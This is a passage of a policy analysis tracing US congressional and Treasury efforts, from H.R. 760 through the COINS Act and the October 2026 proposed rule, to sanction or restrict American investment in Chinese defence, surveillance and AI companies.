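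The Treasury's handling of the NS-CMIC List is better evidence, because the department has been able to add companies to it since June 2021. *Sen. Rick Scott, Rep. Elise Stefanik Introduce Bill to Sanction CCP-Aligned Officials* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott in May, stated that the list had not changed since 2021. This appears correct, at least for additions. A copy of OFAC's *Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List* (2021) circulating in August 2024 was still dated 16 December 2021, and NTD's news report *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist* also found no additions after 2021.

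Pottinger put the number of listed companies at 68 in January 2024 and thought this was a tiny fraction of those working on China's military modernisation. He blamed workload more than bad faith, since the same Treasury staff also had to deal with North Korea, Iran and Russia. Meanwhile, the Defense Department's 1260H List grew from an initial 47 companies to 188 by 2026, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List*. The two lists have different criteria, so not all of those companies necessarily belong under the securities ban. But in their February 2026 letter, McCaul and his colleagues named several that they thought might, including the internet company Tencent, the AI developer Zhipu and the memory-chip maker YMTC.

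This record counts heavily against Barr's forecast. Under presidents of both parties, the Treasury went more than four years without adding a company to a list that only restricts trading in the listed companies' securities. It would very probably not have readily frozen the property of dozens of companies just because it had to write an annual report. Scott and Stefanik evidently also doubted that reports would make the Treasury act, since their 2026 bill would give it one year to add companies that the President has identified as qualifying.

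Reluctant officials can weaken sector restrictions too. Heritage complained that President Biden's order came months late and covered only three technologies, and H.R. 6349 would have left the President to write its technology lists. Once those lists existed, though, the ban would have applied to every investor without a separate decision on each Chinese company.

Barr offered no evidence that his threat would work by itself. The securities ban was already a public warning about the companies it covered, and Hill reported that Hikvision's revenue had grown by 30 percent since its listing. Banks fear blocking far more than a securities ban, so an annual review might have deterred some of them from dealing with these companies. It would probably have deterred fewer after a few years in which the Treasury blocked nobody.

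### What would the side effects have been?

In their November letter, the Financial Services chairmen reported that the Treasury feared H.R. 760 would have "catastrophic" consequences for China. They counted this in the bill's favor, and Barr repeated it at that day's markup. The word comes from Treasury correspondence with the committee's staff in September 2023 and is known only from the bill's backers, who quoted nothing else from the correspondence. It is therefore unclear which companies the Treasury had in mind, or whether officials were describing the February text or the September substitute, which left them more choice of targets.

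The Congressional Budget Office's forecast of small effects does not strictly conflict with this warning, because the office was estimating costs to Americans and the Treasury was apparently worried about China. But the forecast and the warning both depend on how many companies the Treasury would have blocked and how large they were.

China's main mobile phone operators were all on the Defense Department's list. Harrell said that blocking them would have made it impossible for American companies to do business in China, because their staff there could not have used a telephone. OFAC could have issued licences for phone service, and the substitute did not require it to block everyone on the list. Still, a cautious Treasury might have left the largest companies alone to avoid harming Americans in this way. Pottinger said he had also heard Treasury officials worry that heavy use of blocking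 gives other governments a reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar.

Barr and McHenry argued that investment limits would have harmful side effects. Americans on the boards of Chinese companies spread Western standards and learn what the companies are doing, they said, and the Senate's section 1085 would have given those seats to Chinese citizens. But section 1085 required only notice of a deal, so it would not have forced any American off a board. Blocking sanctions would have forced American directors to leave a blocked company unless OFAC allowed them to stay, so the argument also applied to H.R. 760, at least for the companies it named. Harrell doubted that the directors had much influence to lose, because the Chinese state tells companies in strategic sectors what to do regardless of who owns their shares.

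They also warned of a new bureaucracy. Barr objected that H.R. 6349 let the President delegate its powers to any federal agency, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had little confidence in any department but the Treasury. McCaul answered that his bill "does not create a bureaucracy". He was right that it set up no committee to review deals one at a time, but it did authorise money and staff for a new programme. Feddo expected that companies would have to learn a new set of rules alongside the export controls they already followed. OFAC, by contrast, had experienced staff, and banks already checked its lists. Barr called his system "red light, green light", but a company's absence from the list would have meant only that the Treasury had not acted against it, not that the company was harmless.

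Some critics thought these objections were a pretext. Heritage called H.R. 760 "a superficial effort to sound tough on China while avoiding real action", and American Compass argued that McHenry opposed any restriction on investment at all. The evidence for this is good in McHenry's case. In another letter to Yellen, which American Compass quotes, he wrote that he wanted more private investment in China, and more of it from Americans. The charge fits Barr less well. He first proposed sanctions in 2021, two years before this dispute, and H.R. 760 went far beyond investment.

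Barr himself said in January that the two approaches were not necessarily incompatible, and McCaul spoke of taking "the best of both". In *Statement for the Record*, the scholar Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2024) recommended narrow sector restrictions as the main system, with the NS-CMIC List as a supplement. Pottinger also saw room for both tools but warned against a law forcing the government to use them together, since blocking could be "overkill" for a company like a phone operator.

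## What happened to the bill, and which of its ideas became law?

H.R. 760 cleared one House committee in September 2023 and went no further. Congress did not pass a law on outbound investment until December 2025, when it passed the COINS Act. The act kept the bill's test for choosing companies but dropped the freeze on their property and the requirement to sanction them.

### Deadlock between two committees

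The Financial Services Committee approved Barr's bill, H.R. 760, by voice vote on 20 September 2023. But the House had referred the bill primarily to the Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by McCaul, and only secondarily to Financial Services, according to Government Publishing Office records. The bill was therefore still waiting on Foreign Affairs, which never took it up and instead approved H.R. 6349 on 29 November.

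By then the two sides were also fighting over the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. The Senate's version contained section 1085, Cornyn and Casey's notice requirement. House and Senate negotiators are usually reluctant to keep a measure on another committee's subject if that committee's chairman objects, and McHenry did. In their letter of 29 November, Financial Services Republicans urged the armed services committees to prefer sanctions. Congress left section 1085 out of the final law, which it passed in December. McHenry's side had blocked the notice requirement, even though it banned nothing, but could not get its own bill past Foreign Affairs.

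Speaker Mike Johnson asked the two camps to negotiate a common approach, and by September 2024 McCaul expected a compromise that combined company sanctions with sector restrictions. The Financial Services Committee did not file its report on H.R. 760 until 5 December 2024, more than 14 months after approving the bill. The report is labelled "Part I", which allows a second committee to add its own part, but the Foreign Affairs Committee never did. H.R. 760 and H.R. 6349 both expired without a floor vote when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

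### The compromise that fell out of the spending bill

The compromise came close to passing in December 2024. On 17 December, House leaders released a long government funding bill that included outbound investment provisions. The next day Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the bill. Musk complained mainly about its length and cost, while Trump wanted it to deal with the federal debt limit. Speaker Mike Johnson withdrew it, and Congress passed a much shorter bill without the investment provisions.

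Rosa DeLauro, the sponsor of H.R. 3136, suggested that Musk wanted to protect his business interests in China. However, the leaders cut many unrelated measures at the same time, so their removal of the investment provisions does not need a separate explanation.

The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) is a draft dated the evening of 16 December. It probably shows what the negotiators had agreed, though they could have changed the wording before the spending bill came out. Its file name includes Barr's name, so House drafters probably prepared it for him.

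The first part of the draft let the President block the property of companies that knowingly engaged in significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. It used the same test and sanction as H.R. 760 but replaced "shall" with "may". The Treasury would have consulted the State Department and decided which companies met the test, and the President would have had to delegate the sanctions power to the Treasury.

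The second part contained the sector restrictions. The Treasury could have banned investments involving some technologies, and it would have had to write rules requiring investors to report deals involving others within 30 days of completion. Several terms were meant to address complaints about bureaucracy. An investor could have asked the Treasury for a confidential, non-binding opinion on whether a deal was covered. The Treasury would have had to choose, as far as practicable, the least burdensome rules that achieved their purpose, and to carry the burden of proof when it penalised someone. Barr's side had thus accepted sector restrictions and given up compulsory sanctions, while McCaul's side had accepted a sanctions power that was not limited to investment.

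On the day the spending bill came out, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced S. 5571, whose title differed from that of H.R. 760 only in the year. Its text would have required sanctions on anyone the President found to be knowingly operating in China's defence, surveillance technology or "military-civil fusion" sectors. Unlike Barr's substitute, it did not require the operations to be significant.

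Scott's bill relied on currency and banking restrictions instead of freezing property. The President would have had to ban foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction in which a sanctioned company had an interest. The President would also have had to close or restrict the American accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions for such companies. Foreign banks use these correspondent accounts to make payments in dollars, so a bank in Singapore could have lost access to the dollar system by serving a sanctioned chipmaker. But an American supplier might have been able to keep selling to the chipmaker if the chipmaker paid in dollars it already held.

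Scott's bill would also have made it harder for the government to avoid a decision. If the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee asked about a company, the President would have had 30 days to decide whether it met the test and to tell that member whether sanctions would follow. H.R. 760 would have left Congress to wait for the Treasury's reports. But Scott introduced his bill less than three weeks before the Congress ended, and it expired too.

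### From the FIGHT China Act to the COINS Act

In March 2025 Barr and McCaul both backed the FIGHT China Act (H.R. 2246 in the House and S. 1053 in the Senate), which again combined sanctions with sector restrictions. McHenry, the leading opponent of sector restrictions, had left Congress in January. This combination became law on 18 December 2025 as the COINS Act, part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the COINS Act as the first law to create a specific programme to restrict outbound investment.

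The enacted text, in U.S. Congress' *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* (2025), opens with reasoning much closer to McCaul's than to Barr's. It calls investment restrictions necessary because "countless known and unknown entities" are developing technology with both civilian and military uses. "Unknown" recalls the start-ups that company sanctions might have missed. The Act authorises $150 million for each of its first two fiscal years, six times the yearly amount in H.R. 6349.

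Barr's approach survives mainly in section 8511, which creates a new power to sanction companies. It is considerably weaker than H.R. 760.

| | H.R. 760, September 2023 substitute | Draft of December 2024 | COINS Act, section 8511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be sanctioned | Any foreign person knowingly engaged in significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors | Same test, plus a link to China | Same test, plus a link to China |
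| Must the President act? | Yes, after a Treasury finding, unless the President grants a waiver | No | No |
| Sanction | Blocking | Blocking | Ban on investing in the company's equity or debt |
| Yearly report | Companies in the annex to Executive Order 14032 | Companies on the NS-CMIC List | Companies on the NS-CMIC List |
| End date | After seven years, or 30 days after the President ends the emergency if sooner | When the Commerce Department stops listing China as a foreign adversary | 18 December 2032 |

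**Who can be sanctioned.** Section 8511 uses the substitute's test of knowing and significant operations almost word for word, including the definition of "knowingly". But the definitions in section 8512 also require the target to have a link to China. It qualifies if it is incorporated or mainly based there, if it is part of the Chinese state or its leadership, or if such a person controls it or owns at least half of it. H.R. 760 had no such requirement, so unlike section 8511, it could have reached an independent German supplier of the Chinese armed forces.

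The definition is also badly drafted. Items A to E list the links to China, with "or" before E, and the defence and surveillance test follows as item F, after an "and". Someone could read the test as applying only to item E, companies under majority Chinese ownership. On that reading, the President could sanction any company incorporated in China, whatever its business. Congress almost certainly did not intend this. The December 2024 draft put the links in one group and the test in another, so that every target had to have a link to China and meet the test. Section 8511 also requires reports on whether companies on the NS-CMIC List meet the definition, which would have little point if every Chinese company did.

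The sanction lets the President forbid Americans to invest in a company or to buy "significant amounts" of its equity or debt. It goes further than the existing securities ban, which covers only publicly traded securities. If the President named a surveillance start-up with no traded shares, for example, an American venture fund could no longer buy a significant stake in it. But an American cloud provider could still sell the start-up computing time and American banks could still process its payments, both of which H.R. 760 would have stopped.

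Section 8511 closes the gap for private finance that Barr criticised in his findings, except for small holdings, but does not restrict ordinary business. It also does not trigger OFAC's 50 percent rule, which applies to blocked persons, so the investment ban would not automatically extend to companies mostly owned by a sanctioned company.

Section 8513 still exempts imports of goods, in much the same words as H.R. 760. The exemption mattered in H.R. 760 because that bill would have blocked nearly every transaction. Section 8513 deals with investment, and buying cameras from a company is not an investment in it, so the exemption seems to be left over from the earlier bill.

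**Whether the President must act.** Section 8511 says that the President "may" impose sanctions, so a finding that a company meets the test does not by itself trigger them, however clear the case. The section contains no waiver because the President does not need one. Under Barr's substitute, a finding against a company would have led to blocking unless the President granted a waiver. Section 8511 also leaves in place the President's existing power to block a company under IEEPA.

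Section 8511 requires the President to report every year on whether any company on the NS-CMIC List meets its test. The substitute would also have required the government to explain to Congress why it might not block listed companies. Barr had counted on the threat of blocking to frighten banks and suppliers, but the most severe result of the new review is an investment ban, which would give most of the companies' American suppliers no reason to worry.

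Section 8531 covers other lists that the substitute would have used. Every two years, starting by 18 December 2027, the President must report whether Chinese companies on the 1260H List, the Entity List or the Commerce Department's list of military end users qualify for the NS-CMIC List. The reporting clause covers only the lighter securities ban and does not require the Treasury to add qualifying companies. Even so, the law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that companies on the Defense Department's 1260H List may face a higher risk of being added to the Treasury's NS-CMIC List.

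The Act may be stricter than the earlier ban about shares that Americans already own. The earlier ban let existing shareholders keep their shares, but the law firm Skadden's note *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reads the Act as requiring Americans to sell their interests in companies on the NS-CMIC List.

The whole Act, including the sector restrictions, expires seven years after enactment. The title will then cease to have "any force or effect", wording that avoids the substitute's uncertainty about sanctions already in place. A smaller problem is that section 8511 requires yearly reports until December 2033, a year after the section expires.

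As of early December 2026, the President does not appear to have used section 8511. The first report on the NS-CMIC companies is due on 18 December 2026, so Congress does not yet have even the limited means of pressure that the section provides. Use of the power is optional, and the Treasury's record with the NS-CMIC List gives little reason to expect that it will be used often.

### The Treasury begins to enforce the sector rules

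The Treasury has been more active in regulating investment by sector. Its programme under President Biden's order stays in force until new rules replace it, and it received about 100 notices of investments in Chinese chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

The Treasury has also penalised an investor for failing to give notice. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, LLC, an American company, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robotics. Amidi, whose subsidiary runs the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, did not report the deal. The Treasury found it through its own market monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the investment (Newsroom America, *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program,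 Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). According to the Treasury's notice, carried by Targeted News Service, the penalty dates from July 2026, but the department did not announce it until 7 October.

Amidi had to report the deal because of Noematrix's work, and because American parent companies are responsible under the programme for foreign businesses they control. H.R. 760 left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so it would not have covered the Chinese fund. The fine shows that the Treasury can find an unreported private investment, though one fine over a small deal does not show how many others went unreported.

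### The proposed rule of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule to carry out the sector part of the COINS Act. The proposal does not implement section 8511. The Treasury set a public comment deadline of 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

The proposal is much broader than the current programme. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that it would add hypersonic systems, supercomputing and biotechnology, and extend the rules to countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, such as stock purchases.

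The most striking change is to the AI rule, which currently separates systems by their purpose and by the computing power used to train them. The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the speed of AI development, which made it impossible for one threshold to identify the advanced models. Feddo warned of this problem in 2024 as an argument against sector restrictions, but the Treasury has responded by proposing to remove the threshold and restrict the whole sector.

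A broad ban is easier for investors to apply, because they no longer need to find out how a start-up trained its model or whether the model has a military use. But it also covers far more harmless businesses. A company that develops a hotel's chatbot, Harrell's example of a harmless system, would apparently fall under the new ban. Noematrix would too, because the proposed definition includes robots that run on AI models and the investment was above $50,000. Amidi's offence was failing to report the deal, but the proposal would have required it to prevent the deal altogether.

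The proposal is also meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving abroad. Rhodium says the Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American firm's investment in Manus after the Chinese AI start-up moved to Singapore. The new rule would apply based on where a company does its main business, regardless of its formal headquarters, and would also cover companies whose management a Chinese person can direct. It would require Americans who run foreign companies to notify the Treasury of reportable deals that they knowingly direct.

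Company lists reappear, but with a different role. According to Rhodium, a deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report would become illegal if the target or one of its affiliates were on the 1260H List, the Entity List, or the list of military end users. For example, an American fund could normally buy a private stake in a Chinese company that tests and packages ordinary chips, as long as it reported the deal. It could not invest if the company's parent were on the 1260H List.

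This is the closest the Treasury has come to giving the Defense Department's list automatic financial consequences, an idea central to Barr's February 2023 text. The Treasury would not need to make any further finding about a listed company's defence work. But the consequence is far milder than blocking and applies only to companies in the technologies that the rule covers. A listed shipping company, for example, could still raise private American money if it did no work in those fields and no other sanction applied.

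### Another attempt to force the Treasury's hand

Some members of Congress still want stronger sanctions on companies. A bill drafted in December 2025 for Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, would put companies on the NS-CMIC List within 90 days after the Defense Department names them under section 1260H. The Treasury would not get to decide whether a company belonged there.

Rick Scott's Senate bill of 20 May 2026, the *Chinese Communist Party Sanctions Shot Clock Act*, is more cautious. It would amend section 8531 to require the Treasury to add a company to the NS-CMIC List within one year of the President reporting that it qualifies. The first report is not due until December 2027, so the Treasury might not have to add any companies until December 2028. The President could also avoid the deadline by reporting that no company qualifies.

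The Shot Clock Act would only place more of the companies under the securities ban that Barr called inadequate in 2023. Unlike Scott's 2024 bill, it would not restrict their banking or currency dealings. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.
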